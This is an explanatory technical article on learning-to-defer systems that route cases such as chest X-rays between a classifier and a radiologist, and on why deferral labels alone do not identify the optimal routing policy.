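# Why deferral decisions alone do not identify the optimal policy for routing cases between humans and AI

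## Routing cases between a machine and a human

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies models that answer some cases and pass the others to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on Facebook and similar platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) lists more recent uses, including scoring sleep recordings and finding animals in camera-trap photographs.

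A deferral policy is a rule r(x) that takes the features x of a case and returns 1 to send the case to the human or 0 to leave it to the machine. It is also called a rejector, router or selector in the literature. A good deferral policy sends the human the cases that the human is more likely than the machine to get right. It therefore depends on the error rates of both the human and the machine, and a list of past deferrals contains neither.

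The idea of routing cases between a model and a human grew out of rejection learning, which goes back to work by C. Chow in 1957 and 1970. In rejection learning, a model may decline to answer, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the human incurs on the case, and named the result learning to defer. They did this because somebody usually still has to decide after a refusal, and that person makes mistakes too, more on some cases than on others. Mozannar and Sontag then gave the optimal policy for ordinary classification, along with a training method that recovers it given enough data.

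### The clinic and its deferral loss

For example, a clinic might have either a classifier or a radiologist check each chest X-ray for pneumonia. The features x are the image and any other input to the classifier. Y is the true answer, which the clinic may learn later from the course of the illness or from a better test. The classifier's answer is h(x), and the radiologist's answer is M.

The machine's answer is a function of x, so the same features always produce the same answer. The radiologist's answer M, like Y, remains random even after x is known, because two radiologists can disagree about one image, and a radiologist may know things about the patient that the classifier never receives. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a documented example from another part of medicine. Physicians who judge acute gastrointestinal bleeding may consider a patient's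 use of anticoagulants, which the standard nine-variable risk score leaves out.

Each reader's mistakes have a cost. Write ℓ_H(Y, M) for the loss when the human answers and ℓ_AI(Y, h(x)) for the loss when the machine does. The deferral loss of a policy r is the expected loss of the whole system:

L(r) = E[ r(X)·ℓ_H(Y, M) + (1 − r(X))·ℓ_AI(Y, h(X)) ]

Since r(x) is 0 or 1, exactly one of the two terms counts for each scan. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) use this form in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. The optimal deferral policy is the one with the lowest deferral loss on the true distribution of cases, which includes all the scans the clinic could receive, in the proportions in which they arrive, not only those already in its files.

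The simplest choice is 0–1 loss, which assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the deferral loss is the system's error rate. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, which a real clinic would probably dispute. It also ignores the radiologist's time. Some versions add a penalty for each consultation, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) does. Most of the literature sets this penalty to zero, according to Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues.

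As a further simplification, the clinic's classifier is already trained, and only the policy is open to choice. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the two-stage setting. In the single-stage setting, one procedure learns the classifier and policy together, which helps when the classifier is simple. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. A line fitted to all the patients separates the sick from the healthy badly in both groups. If the expert already handles the larger group perfectly, the line can be fitted to the smaller group alone, where it works well. The clinic here cannot refit its classifier, so it can only choose which patients to send to the classifier and which to the expert.

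### Four possible events and the optimal policy

On any scan, either only the human is right, only the machine is right, both are right, or both are wrong. For scans with features x, these outcomes have probabilities p10, p01, p11 and p00, which add up to 1. The first digit stands for the human and the second for the machine, and 1 means right.

Suppose the clinic takes bedside films, which come from a portable unit and are often blurred, and standard films, which come from the X-ray room. Suppose also that all films of the same kind have the same four probabilities given their features. The figures below are invented.

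| | Bedside films | Standard films |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human right (p10) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Only the machine right (p01) | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Both right (p11) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Both wrong (p00) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Human's accuracy (p11 + p10) | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Machine's accuracy (p11 + p01) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Human advantage Δ (p10 − p01) | −0.10 | +0.07 |

The optimal policy under 0–1 loss follows in a few steps. Fix the features x. If the policy defers, the system errs whenever the human is wrong, which has probability p01 + p00. If the policy does not defer, the system errs whenever the machine is wrong, with probability p10 + p00. Deferring therefore lowers the chance of an error by

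(p10 + p00) − (p01 + p00) = p10 − p01 = Δ(x).

The quantity Δ is the human advantage: the human's probability of being right minus the machine's. Averaging over all scans gives

L(r) = E[ p10(X) + p00(X) ] − E[ r(X)·Δ(X) ].

The first term is the error rate of the classifier working alone, which the policy does not affect. The choice of r(x) for one kind of scan does not constrain the choice for another, so each x can be considered separately. The second term is therefore largest when r(x) is 1 wherever Δ(x) is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, which means the optimal policy defers when Δ(x) > 0.

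When Δ = 0, Mozannar and Sontag's version of the rule sends the case to the human, a convention that does not affect the error rate. Their version also compares the human with the best possible classifier based on x. If the classifier is already in place, the comparison uses its own accuracy instead. If consulting the human carries a penalty c, measured in units of one error, the condition for doing so becomes Δ > c.

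Ties, the scans on which both readers are right or both are wrong, affect the system's accuracy but not which reader it should ask. If the share of scans on which both readers fail doubled, and the increase came entirely from scans on which both had succeeded, the optimal policy would not change.

The size of Δ is how much a routing mistake raises the error rate. Sending bedside films to the radiologist adds ten errors per hundred films, and leaving standard films to the machine adds seven.

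"Optimal" here means best among policies that use only x. On bedside films, the optimal policy uses the classifier every time and has an error rate of 30%. The classifier and the human reader are both wrong on only 15% of these films, so someone who could tell in advance which of them would be right could halve the errors. No policy based on x can do this, because the odds of each being right, given x, are the same for every bedside film.

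Deferral also sends each case to either the machine or the human, so it never combines their information. Pugnana and colleagues construct a task with four possible answers in which the machine has access to one yes-or-no fact, the human has access to another, and the two facts together determine the answer. The machine and the human are each right half the time on their own, and no deferral policy does better, but a system that used both facts would always be right.

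### Why low confidence is not enough

Most classifiers output a confidence with each answer, and an obvious policy is to defer to the radiologist when confidence is low. This policy can go wrong because it uses no information about the radiologist. In the clinic, suppose the classifier's confidence matches its true accuracy, which is 70% on bedside films and 90% on standard films. Suppose also that half the scans are of each kind and that the clinic defers whenever confidence is below 80%.

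| Policy | Error on bedside films | Error on standard films | Deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Radiologist reads everything | 40% | 3% | 21.5% |
| Defer when confidence is below 80% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Defer when Δ is positive | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |

The confidence rule does worse than either reader alone. It sends the radiologist the blurred films, which the radiologist reads even less well than the classifier does, and withholds the clear ones, which the radiologist reads excellently. No threshold gets the error rate below 20%, which the clinic achieves by never deferring. That happens when the threshold is below 70%. Above 90% the clinic always defers, and in between it follows the bad policy in the table. The rule fails even though the confidence figures are perfectly accurate, because they measure only the classifier's accuracy and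 the best routing also depends on the radiologist's.

Madras and colleagues made the same point with an example from skin cancer diagnosis. A model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so its confidence on them is low. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should still answer.

Confidence does suffice when the radiologist is equally accurate on every scan. If that accuracy is 85%, Δ is 0.85 minus the classifier's accuracy, and deferring whenever confidence falls below 85% is optimal. Madras and colleagues proved more generally that learning to defer and rejection learning have the same objective when the human's loss is constant. The confidence rule therefore depends on the assumption that people find every case equally hard.

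Madras and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by design. Real records of human decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the human with a second classifier that had extra information, then flipped its answers 30% of the time within one subgroup. The subgroup was people younger than average in data on criminal defendants, and men in health-insurance data. The models that learned to defer passed fewer cases from that subgroup to the simulated human than the rejection-learning models did, and the system as a whole was more accurate at every rate of deferral. This is good evidence that a learning procedure can find a planted human weakness, but it is no evidence about how doctors' weaknesses are actually distributed.

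*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined photographs of the retina that several doctors had graded individually for diabetic eye disease. The true answer for each image came from a panel discussion among doctors. The algorithm's error rate was 4%, compared with about 5.5% for the doctors, but the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the images. The best division of the images between doctors and algorithm lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, half a point below automating everything. Some of that half-point reduction came from extra readings of the remaining images, which the calculation assigned to doctors using the time saved by automating the easy ones.

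Raghu and colleagues also tried the confidence rule. Sorting the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone beat both full automation and full human reading. Sorting them by the predicted difference between the algorithm's and the human's error probabilities worked better, and sorting by the true difference worked much better still. So on real images low confidence was a useful but incomplete signal, and the invented clinic is close to a worst case. But nobody can tell which of the two situations they are in from the classifier's confidence without information about the human.

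### Policies, labels, logs and frequencies

The word "defer" turns up in several kinds of record, and they answer different questions. One bedside film is enough to separate them.

The clinic has calculated the optimal policy and follows it, so r(x) = 0 for bedside films. The policy is a rule set before any given film is taken, and it treats all films with the same features the same way.

Suppose the system applies its rule to a film, the classifier answers "no pneumonia", and the log records "do not defer". This logged decision shows what a deployed system did with one case before anyone knew who would be right. It doesn't show what the radiologist would have answered, because the radiologist never read the film. Palomba and colleagues describe this in terms of causal inference. Each case has two potential outcomes, the result if the human answers and the result if the machine does, and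 the system's output reveals only one of them.

A month later the clinic reviews a batch of old films. A radiologist reads this one without seeing the classifier's answer and reports pneumonia, which a CT scan from the same week confirms. Only the radiologist was right, so the reviewer marks the film "defer". This mark is a deferral label, a judgment on one past case made by comparing the actual errors of human and machine. Charusaie and Samadi analyse a procedure that labels a whole dataset this way, to provide data for learning a policy. If the radiologist and the classifier had both been right, or both wrong, the reviewer would have needed a tie rule, a convention for which label ties receive. Either label is equally good for a tied case taken by itself. In their first worked example, Charusaie and Samadi mark every tie "do not defer".

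The film now has a policy value of 0, a log entry of "do not defer" and a label of "defer". These can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the policy had to act on x alone, while the reviewer also used Y and M in hindsight. Even under the best possible policy, 15 of every 100 bedside films will look in hindsight as if they should have gone to the radiologist. Sending all bedside films to the radiologist would correct the errors on those 15 but cause errors on 25 others.

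The last term, the deferral frequency q, is the share of cases with given features that carry the label or log entry "defer". Among bedside films, with ties marked "do not defer", the frequency of "defer" labels is p10, or 15%, while the frequency of "defer" in the log is 0%. If the clinic switched to the confidence rule, the log frequency for bedside films would rise to 100%, but the label frequency would stay at 15%, because labels depend on who was right, not on who was asked. Readers can therefore interpret a report that "15% of these cases were deferrals" only if they know whether it summarises labels or log entries.

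Taken at face value, the frequency of "defer" labels is a poor guide to the optimal policy. The radiologist should read the standard films rather than the bedside films, even though standard films receive "defer" labels less often, only 9% of the time.

### Identifiability

Statisticians divide the question of whether more labels would help into two parts. The first concerns the noise in a limited sample. The second, called identifiability, concerns what would remain unknown even with an unlimited sample. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word in 1949 for the study of "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

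*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability broadly enough to cover a policy. The definition uses a collection of possible worlds, a function that gives what an observer would see in each world, and a function that gives the quantity the observer wants to know. That quantity is identifiable from an observation if and only if it has the same value in every world that produces the observation.

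For the clinic, a possible world is a joint distribution of features, true answers and human answers, with the classifier held fixed. The observer wants to know the optimal deferral policy. Depending on the records, the observer might see the distribution of deferral labels among scans with given features, the distribution of log entries, or the full set of answers and outcomes. Whether the optimal policy is identifiable therefore depends on which records the observer has. It also depends on the assumptions, because they rule out some possible worlds. Basse and Bojinov distinguish identifiability at one particular observation from identifiability everywhere, since a kind of record that does not identify the optimal policy in general can still identify it for particular observed values.

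Two ways of not knowing the sign of Δ on bedside films show the difference:

- The clinic has 20 films with both answers and the truth. The estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 0.14, more than the 0.10 it is trying to detect. With 2,000 films the standard error is 0.014, and the question is closed.
- The clinic has ten million films but kept only a note of whether the two answers differed. They differed on 40%. That fits p10 = 0.15 and p01 = 0.25, and it fits the reverse equally well.

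In the first line, there are too few films, and collecting more solves the problem. In the second, more films wouldn't help even after ten million, because two worlds with opposite optimal policies produce the same 40%. Only a different kind of record would help, such as a note of who was right when the answers differed.

A quantity can be identifiable and still be too hard to estimate in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of statistical models of choice, shows this with simulated data. One parameter of its model was identifiable in theory, but adding the data that identified it made a practically negligible difference. For another parameter, doubling the number of relevant choices cut the typical estimation error by 27%. Similarly, in the clinic, a full record of answers and outcomes identifies the sign of Δ wherever Δ is not zero, but the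 clinic might need years to learn the sign for a rare kind of scan with Δ close to zero.

Charusaie and Samadi show that deferral labels can fail to identify the optimal policy even with unlimited labelled datasets. An observer would then know exactly how often each x is labelled "defer", but some pairs of distributions have the same frequencies at every x and need opposite policies.

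## Two distributions with the same deferral labels and opposite best policies

To learn a policy from deferral labels, a clinic labels its old scans in hindsight, then trains a model to predict those labels from the features x. The model routes new scans before the correct answer or the radiologist's answer is known.

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez train a classifier and a policy together. During training, they find the best division of the training cases between human and machine directly from the true answers and the human's predictions. After training the final classifier, they fit a separate model that approximates this division from x alone. The approximation was good in their experiments.

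A clinic can closely approximate the best labels and still end up with the worse of two policies.

### Labelling a dataset with Algorithm 2

Charusaie and Samadi's labelling procedure appears in their paper as Algorithm 2. It takes a set of past cases and a budget, which is the largest number of them that the human has time for. For each case it subtracts the machine's loss from the human's. Under 0–1 loss the difference is −1 if only the human was right, 0 for a tie and +1 if only the machine was right. The cases with a difference of zero or less form a set A, on which the human did at least as well as the machine. What happens next depends on the size of A:

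- If A is larger than the budget, the cases with the lowest differences get the label "defer" until the budget runs out.
- Otherwise, every case in A gets the label "defer".

All remaining cases get "do not defer".

The published algorithm reverses these two branches. It defers all of A when A is too large for the budget, and uses the whole budget when A is small. Suppose A contains 300 of 900 scans. With a budget of 200, the printed algorithm defers 300. With a budget of 450, it defers 150 scans that the radiologist got wrong and the classifier got right. With no limit, it defers everything, whatever the data. Charusaie and Samadi's proof about the algorithm correctly sets the number of deferred cases to the smaller of the budget and the size of A, so the error in the printed steps doesn't affect the theorem.

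The theorem is that no other assignment of "defer" and "do not defer" within the budget has a lower deferral loss than these labels on the n cases they come from, and that a randomised assignment can lower the loss by at most 1/n. It assumes that no two cases have the same features, which is realistic for X-ray images. Any list of labels then counts as a policy for the dataset, because it never gives identical x's different labels. Such a policy can use knowledge of who was right on each scan. If the radiologist alone got 300 scans right and the classifier alone got the other 600 right, the labels send every scan to whichever was right, giving an error rate of zero that nobody can expect on new scans.

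From here on there is no budget limit, as in Charusaie and Samadi's proof. The only remaining choice is how to handle ties. The corrected Algorithm 2 includes ties in A and labels them "defer", unlike the first worked example.

### Proposition 5.4

The main result is Proposition 5.4, which Charusaie and Samadi title "Impossibility of generalization of deferral labels". Take any deterministic rule that turns the 0–1 losses of the human and the machine into the best labels for a dataset. The proposition states that there are then two distributions of cases, μ1 and μ2, for which the following hold:

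- The features and labels together have the same distribution under μ1 as under μ2.
- Under each distribution, its own optimal policy has a deferral loss of at most 1/3.
- Under each distribution, the optimal policy for the other one has a deferral loss of exactly 2/3.

So a clinic that picks the wrong policy of the two makes at least twice as many errors as it would with the other, and it cannot tell from the labels which policy is wrong.

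1. For each past case, the learner gets the features x and the deferral label, and nothing else.
2. The label is a fixed function of two facts about the case: whether the human was right and whether the machine was right.
3. Past cases are independent draws from one distribution. However many there are, all the learner can find out is how common each x is and how often it gets the label "defer", which is q(x).
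4. The optimal policy depends on the sign of the human advantage, Δ(x) = p10 − p01.
5. For every way of labelling ties, there are two distributions that have the same q(x) at every x but need opposite policies.

Any method of getting from labels to a policy therefore produces the same policy for both distributions. That policy is wrong for at least one of them, so the labels do not identify the optimal policy.

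The first two premises describe a procedure, so a clinic can avoid them by using a different one. The third follows from independent sampling, and the fourth is the formula for the optimal policy. The fifth is the main mathematical step, which Charusaie and Samadi explain by counting bits. Recording who was right on a case takes two bits, one for the human and one for the machine, but a deferral label has only one. The four possible events therefore share two labels, and some events with different implications for the policy get the same label.

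In symbols, a sensible label is always "defer" when only the human was right and "do not defer" when only the machine was right. The treatment of ties comes down to two switches. Let a be 1 if the rule labels a case "defer" when both were wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. Let b do the same for cases on which both were right. Then

q = p10 + a·p00 + b·p11.

The optimal policy depends on the difference between p10 and p01, which the label frequency q does not determine. The formula for q doesn't include p01. A change in p01 can affect q only because the four probabilities must add up to 1, and the probabilities of ties can change to offset it, leaving q the same.

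### Two clinics with 900 scans each

Two invented clinics show the problem for the simplest tie rule, which labels every tie "do not defer". Each clinic has labelled 900 scans. For simplicity, the four probabilities are the same for every x, so no feature of a scan makes it a better or worse candidate for the radiologist.

| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist right | 300 | 300 |
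| Only the classifier right | 0 | 600 |
| Both right | 300 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 0 |
| Scans with the label "defer" | 300 | 300 |
| Errors if the radiologist reads everything | 300 | 600 |
| Errors if the classifier reads everything | 600 | 300 |

Both clinics have q = 1/3. In clinic 1 the other 600 scans are ties, and in clinic 2 they are scans on which the classifier was right and the radiologist wrong. The label "do not defer" covers both kinds of scan. The human advantage is +1/3 in clinic 1 and −1/3 in clinic 2, so clinic 1 should send every scan to the radiologist and clinic 2 should send none.

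Sending only some of the scans to the radiologist doesn't help. Suppose a learner uses the labels to choose a share s of the scans, and sends that share, selected at random, to the radiologist. The expected number of errors is 600 − 300s in clinic 1 and 300 + 300s in clinic 2. The total is 900 for every s, while someone who knew which clinic was which would make 600 errors in total. The choice of s only changes how the 300 extra errors are split between the two clinics.

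An ordinary model trained on these labels would predict the more common one, "do not defer", for every scan. That policy is right for clinic 2 but wrong for clinic 1, where it doubles the errors. Changing the cut-off on q wouldn't fix this, because any cut-off gives the same policy in both clinics.

Cut-offs also fail in the earlier clinic, where bedside films are labeled "defer" more often than standard films. Any cut-off low enough to send the standard films to the radiologist also sends the bedside films, so no cut-off can produce the optimal policy, which sends only the standard films.

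### The four tie rules and the errors in the proof

The two switches a and b allow four deterministic tie rules, and the published proof gives a pair of distributions for each. In every pair, the four probabilities are the same for all x, so the only policies to compare are "always defer" and "never defer". The loss from always deferring is the human's error rate, p01 + p00, and the loss from never deferring is the machine's error rate, p10 + p00. The table lists Charusaie and Samadi's distributions with the losses calculated from these formulas. Bold marks the losses that the published proof gives as 2/3.

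| Cases with the label "defer" | q | Distribution | Loss if always deferring | Loss if never deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human right (a = 0, b = 0) | 1/3 | μ1: p10 = 1/3, p11 = 2/3 | 0 | **1/3** |
| Only the human right (a = 0, b = 0) | 1/3 | μ2: p10 = 1/3, p01 = 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Machine wrong (a = 1, b = 0) | 1/3 | μ1: p10 = 1/3, p01 = 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Machine wrong (a = 1, b = 0) | 1/3 | μ2: p10 = 1/3, p11 = 2/3 | 0 | **1/3** |
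| Human right (a = 0, b = 1) | 2/3 | μ1: p01 = 1/3, p10 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Human right (a = 0, b = 1) | 2/3 | μ2: p01 = 1/3, p11 = 2/3 | **1/3** | 0 |
| All except only the machine right (a = 1, b = 1) | 2/3 | μ1: p01 = 1/3, p10 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All except only the machine right (a = 1, b = 1) | 2/3 | μ2: p01 = p11 = p00 = 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The mistake is easiest to see in the first row. Under μ1, the machine is right only when the human is also right, which is two thirds of the time, so never deferring has an error rate of 1/3. The published figure of 2/3 is the machine's accuracy. More generally, when all x are alike, the error rates of the two policies have to differ by the size of Δ, which is 1/3 in all eight distributions, so a difference between 0 and 2/3 can't be right.

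Charusaie and Samadi's preprint has the same figures, so the mistake predates the conference version. Charusaie (2025) restates the proposition with the constants 1/3 and 2/3 in the slides for a talk, *Optimal Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer*. For the last tie rule, the distributions are correct, but the closing lines of the proof are garbled. They should give each distribution a loss of 1/3 under its own policy and 2/3 under the other distribution's policy.

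The main conclusion still holds. In each pair, the label frequencies agree and the best policies are opposite, so labels do not identify the optimal policy under any of the four rules. However, for three of the rules, the published proof does not establish the 2/3 stated in the proposition.

The two clinics with 900 scans are the missing pair for the rule that labels all ties "do not defer". At each clinic, its own policy has a loss of 1/3 and the other clinic's policy has a loss of 2/3, as the proposition requires. Swapping the human and the machine in Charusaie and Samadi's pair for the last tie rule gives this pair.

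Changing the numbers is not enough for the other two rules. Under the rule "defer if the machine erred", q is the machine's error rate, which is also the loss from never deferring. Two distributions with the same q must therefore have the same loss from never deferring. But if all x are alike, that loss has to be at most 1/3 in the distribution where never deferring is optimal and 2/3 in the one where it is wrong. The rule "defer if the human was right" has the same problem with always deferring, because q is then the human's accuracy.

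Error rates can also vary with x, here the patient's age group. Suppose two more clinics each have 450 scans of adults and 450 scans of children, and the classifier errs on a third of the scans in each group. In one clinic, the radiologist is right on every adult and wrong on every child, and in the other the reverse is true. The rule "defer if the machine erred" labels a third of the scans in each group "defer" in both clinics.

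The first clinic should send adults to the radiologist, who makes no errors on them, and children to the classifier, which makes 150 errors, for a loss of 150/900, or 1/6. If it uses the second clinic's policy instead, the radiologist misreads all 450 children and the classifier misreads 150 adults, for a loss of 600/900, or 2/3. The same figures hold for the second clinic with the groups exchanged. For the rule "defer if the human was right", the example swaps the error rates of the radiologist and the classifier, so the radiologist errs on a third of the scans in each group, while the classifier is always right on one group and always wrong on the other.

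Proposition 5.4 is true as stated for all four rules, though three of them need different distributions from the published ones. The exact constants matter little, and the example doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption that a radiologist misreads every child's scan. If the radiologist is right on 90% of one group and 50% of the other, the two clinics still have identical deferral labels and need opposite policies. In 900 scans, the right policy makes 195 errors and the wrong one makes 375.

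The truth and the classifier's answers can be exactly the same in the adults' and children's clinics, with only the radiologist different. The rule "defer if the machine erred" would then produce the same labels in both, because it depends only on the classifier's errors. A model trained on these labels estimates the classifier's confidence. Like the policy of deferring when confidence is low, it goes wrong because it ignores how well the radiologist performs.

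### Testing the premises

Neither more data nor a larger model would help. Going from 900 scans to nine million would only make the estimate of q = 1/3 more precise, and a larger model would still have to learn the same function in both clinics.

The result also holds for more realistic distributions than clinic 2's, where the radiologist and the classifier are never right about the same scan. Real readers are usually both right about the easy ones, as in the earlier example of bedside films. Suppose the radiologist in that example improves on films that the classifier already gets right, so that 20 films in every 100 move from "only the machine right" to "both right". The radiologist's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while the classifier's stays at 70%, so Δ goes from −0.10 to +0.10 and the optimal policy switches. If ties are labelled "do not defer", the frequency of "defer" is 15% both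 before and after, because the films on which the radiologist improved are labelled "do not defer" in both cases.

The proposition claims only that such pairs of distributions exist. A policy learned from labels can still be good, and the good results that Okati and colleagues report are compatible with the proposition. In clinic 2, the majority label gives the optimal policy. But the labels from clinic 2 look exactly like those from clinic 1, so a clinic needs other evidence to decide whether to trust them. For example, someone who knew that the radiologist was right on 600 of the 900 scans could rule out clinic 2.

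The easiest premise for a clinic to drop is that the learner has only features and labels. Whoever made the labels had the truth and both the human's and the AI's answers, and Charusaie and Samadi point out that the optimal policy can be found when both losses are available. A clinic that holds the full dataset can therefore avoid the problem by not reducing the two answers to one label before training, but an outsider who receives only the labels cannot.

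The labels still don't identify the best policy when the radiologist's time is limited, a case the published proof leaves out. Suppose the radiologist can read at most 270 scans in each of the original two clinics. The corrected Algorithm 2 gives priority to scans that only the radiologist got right. Each clinic has 300 of these, so the algorithm labels 270 scans "defer" in each. Clinic 1 should still use the whole budget, which lowers its expected errors from 600 to 510. Clinic 2 should still defer nothing, because using the budget would raise its expected errors from 300 to 390. Choosing the wrong policy therefore adds 90 expected errors in either clinic, fewer than it would without the limit, because fewer scans can be deferred.

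When some mistakes are worse than others, unlike under 0–1 loss, deferral labels can fail to identify the best policy even without ties. Suppose the classifier answers "healthy" on every scan in some group, and the radiologist is right on 60% of them and raises a false alarm on the other 40%. The 60% are labeled "defer" because the patient was ill and the classifier missed it. Let the loss be 3 for a false alarm, 1 for a missed mild pneumonia and 10 for a missed severe one. If all the missed cases were mild, the classifier's loss is 60 per hundred scans and the radiologist's is 120. If they were all severe, the classifier's loss is 600 and the radiologist's is still 120. The labels are the same in both situations because they record which reader did better but not by how much.

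The one real gap in the proof is that it covers only deterministic tie rules. It does not cover a reviewer who flips a coin for every tie, and coin-flipped labels behave quite differently.

### Similar-sounding results

Proposition 5.4 differs from the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result in learning theory which says that for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which it generalises badly. Charusaie and Samadi note that the learner in the no-free-lunch setting fails because its limited sample leaves too much open about cases it has not seen, whereas a learner given deferral labels may see infinitely many datasets and still fail, because none of them contains the information it needs. The no-free-lunch theorem also finds a bad distribution for each algorithm separately, while every algorithm that works from the deferral labels fails on at least one of clinics 1 and 2.

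*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) has a lemma with a similar-sounding heading, "The impossibility of arbitrary deferral policies", but it concerns deferral in the other direction: a person decides when to follow an algorithm. In one example, a physician ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, while a colleague ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. The designer has to supply one score for everybody. The lemma states that unless the score equals E[Y | X], the true average outcome given the features, some pattern of compliance makes it do worse than a constant guess on the cases where the user follows it.

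Suppose the score differs from the true average outcome for some kind of patient, and a user follows it only for those patients. Predicting that average, a constant, would give a lower squared error on them than the score does. Alur and colleagues conclude that no realistic score is safe against every user, because nobody can learn E[Y | X] exactly from finite data.

In their lemma, the designer doesn't know how people will use a prediction and has only finite data. With unlimited records of features and outcomes, the designer could learn E[Y | X] and satisfy every user at once. The problem also shrinks if users are predictable. Alur and colleagues prove that when a simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree, describes each user's habits, one predictor can be nearly optimal for all of them. Neither more data nor more predictable users would help with clinics 1 and 2, where the data are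 already unlimited and no user is unpredictable.

The third result shares the word "identifiability" with this one. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that can defer to any of several experts, and traces a loss of accuracy to "expert identifiability", the difficulty of learning which expert to trust. The difficulty arises in training because the usual loss adds a term for every expert who was right, which in effect divides each answer's probability by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.1, and every expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert, the divisor is 1.8 and the gap between the two answers shrinks from 0.8 to 0.44. With twenty experts, the divisor is 17 and the gap is less than 0.05, so a classifier can easily confuse them.

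Liu and colleagues observed the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts on dog breeds. As the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0%, even though adding experts cannot make the optimal policy worse. They then changed the training loss so that it counts at most one correct expert per photograph, the one the model rates highest. The error rate was then 42.1% with 4 experts and 41.3% with 20.

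The training data here include the truth and every expert's answer, so the accuracies that the optimal policy depends on are identifiable in Koopmans's sense. The problem comes from the method used to estimate them. Liu and colleagues also say that their problem does not arise when there is only one expert, as in Clinics 1 and 2, which have one radiologist each.

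## What a deferral frequency does and does not determine

Some deferral frequencies are consistent with two situations that call for opposite policies, but others are enough to determine the optimal policy. Suppose an outsider learns that 90% of a certain kind of scan are labeled "defer", and that the reviewer marked every tie "do not defer". The radiologist alone was right on that 90%, so the classifier alone was right on at most 10%, and the radiologist should read this kind of scan. In Basse and Bojinov's terms, the optimal policy is identifiable at this observation.

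The conclusions an outsider can draw depend on q and on the tie rule. The ranges below come from the formula q = p10 + a·p00 + b·p11, not from a published result. As before, a is 1 if the rule labels a case "defer" when both readers were wrong, and b is 1 if it does so when both were right.

### The range of Δ under each tie rule

Suppose the reviewer marks ties "do not defer". Then q = p10, the share of scans that only the radiologist got right. The remaining 1 − q are a mixture of ties and scans that only the classifier got right, in unknown proportions. So p01 can be anything from 0, if they are all ties, to 1 − q, if none are. Since Δ = p10 − p01, Δ can be anything from 2q − 1 to q. If q is greater than 1/2, this whole range is positive, so deferring must be best.

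If ties go to the human, only the scans that the classifier alone got right are labeled "do not defer", so p01 = 1 − q. Since p10 can be anything from 0 to q, Δ lies between q − 1 and 2q − 1. With this tie rule, if q is below 1/2, Δ must be negative and the classifier should keep the scans.

Under the rule "defer if the machine erred", q is the classifier's error rate, so Δ can range from q − 1, if the radiologist is always wrong, to q, if the radiologist is always right. Under the rule "defer if the human was right", q is the radiologist's accuracy, and Δ has the same range because the classifier could be anything from always right to always wrong. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, this range includes both positive and negative values.

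| Cases with the label "defer" | q equals | Range of Δ | Frequencies that settle the sign (0 < q < 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human right | p10 | 2q − 1 to q | Above 1/2: defer |
| All except only the machine right | 1 − p01 | q − 1 to 2q − 1 | Below 1/2: do not defer |
| Machine wrong | p10 + p00 | q − 1 to q | None |
| Human right | p10 + p11 | q − 1 to q | None |

For the bedside films in the earlier example, where Δ is −0.10, giving ties to the machine produces q = 0.15 and a range from −0.70 to 0.15. Giving ties to the human produces q = 0.75 and a range from −0.25 to 0.50. Both ranges include zero, so neither determines the sign of Δ. For the standard films, where Δ is 0.07, giving ties to the human produces q = 0.98 and a range from −0.02 to 0.96, which is almost entirely positive. An outsider still can't prove that the radiologist should read these films, but can prove that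 having the radiologist read them would add at most two errors per hundred films.

The frequencies that determine the sign are probably rare in practice. If ties go to the machine, q above 1/2 means the classifier is wrong on more than half the scans. In a yes-or-no task such as detecting pneumonia, the clinic could improve such a classifier by reversing its answers. If ties go to the human, q below 1/2 means the radiologist is wrong on more than half the scans. Such error rates are more plausible in tasks with many possible answers, such as naming the species in a camera-trap photograph.

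An outsider who doesn't know the tie rule can infer even less. The four ranges together cover everything from q − 1 to q, so no frequency strictly between 0 and 1 determines the sign.

Pooling different kinds of scan also weakens the conclusion. Suppose two equally common kinds have deferral frequencies of 90% and 30%, with ties going to the machine, and a report gives only the pooled figure of 60%. That figure proves that sending every scan to the radiologist beats sending none, but it doesn't show whether scans of the second kind should go to the radiologist.

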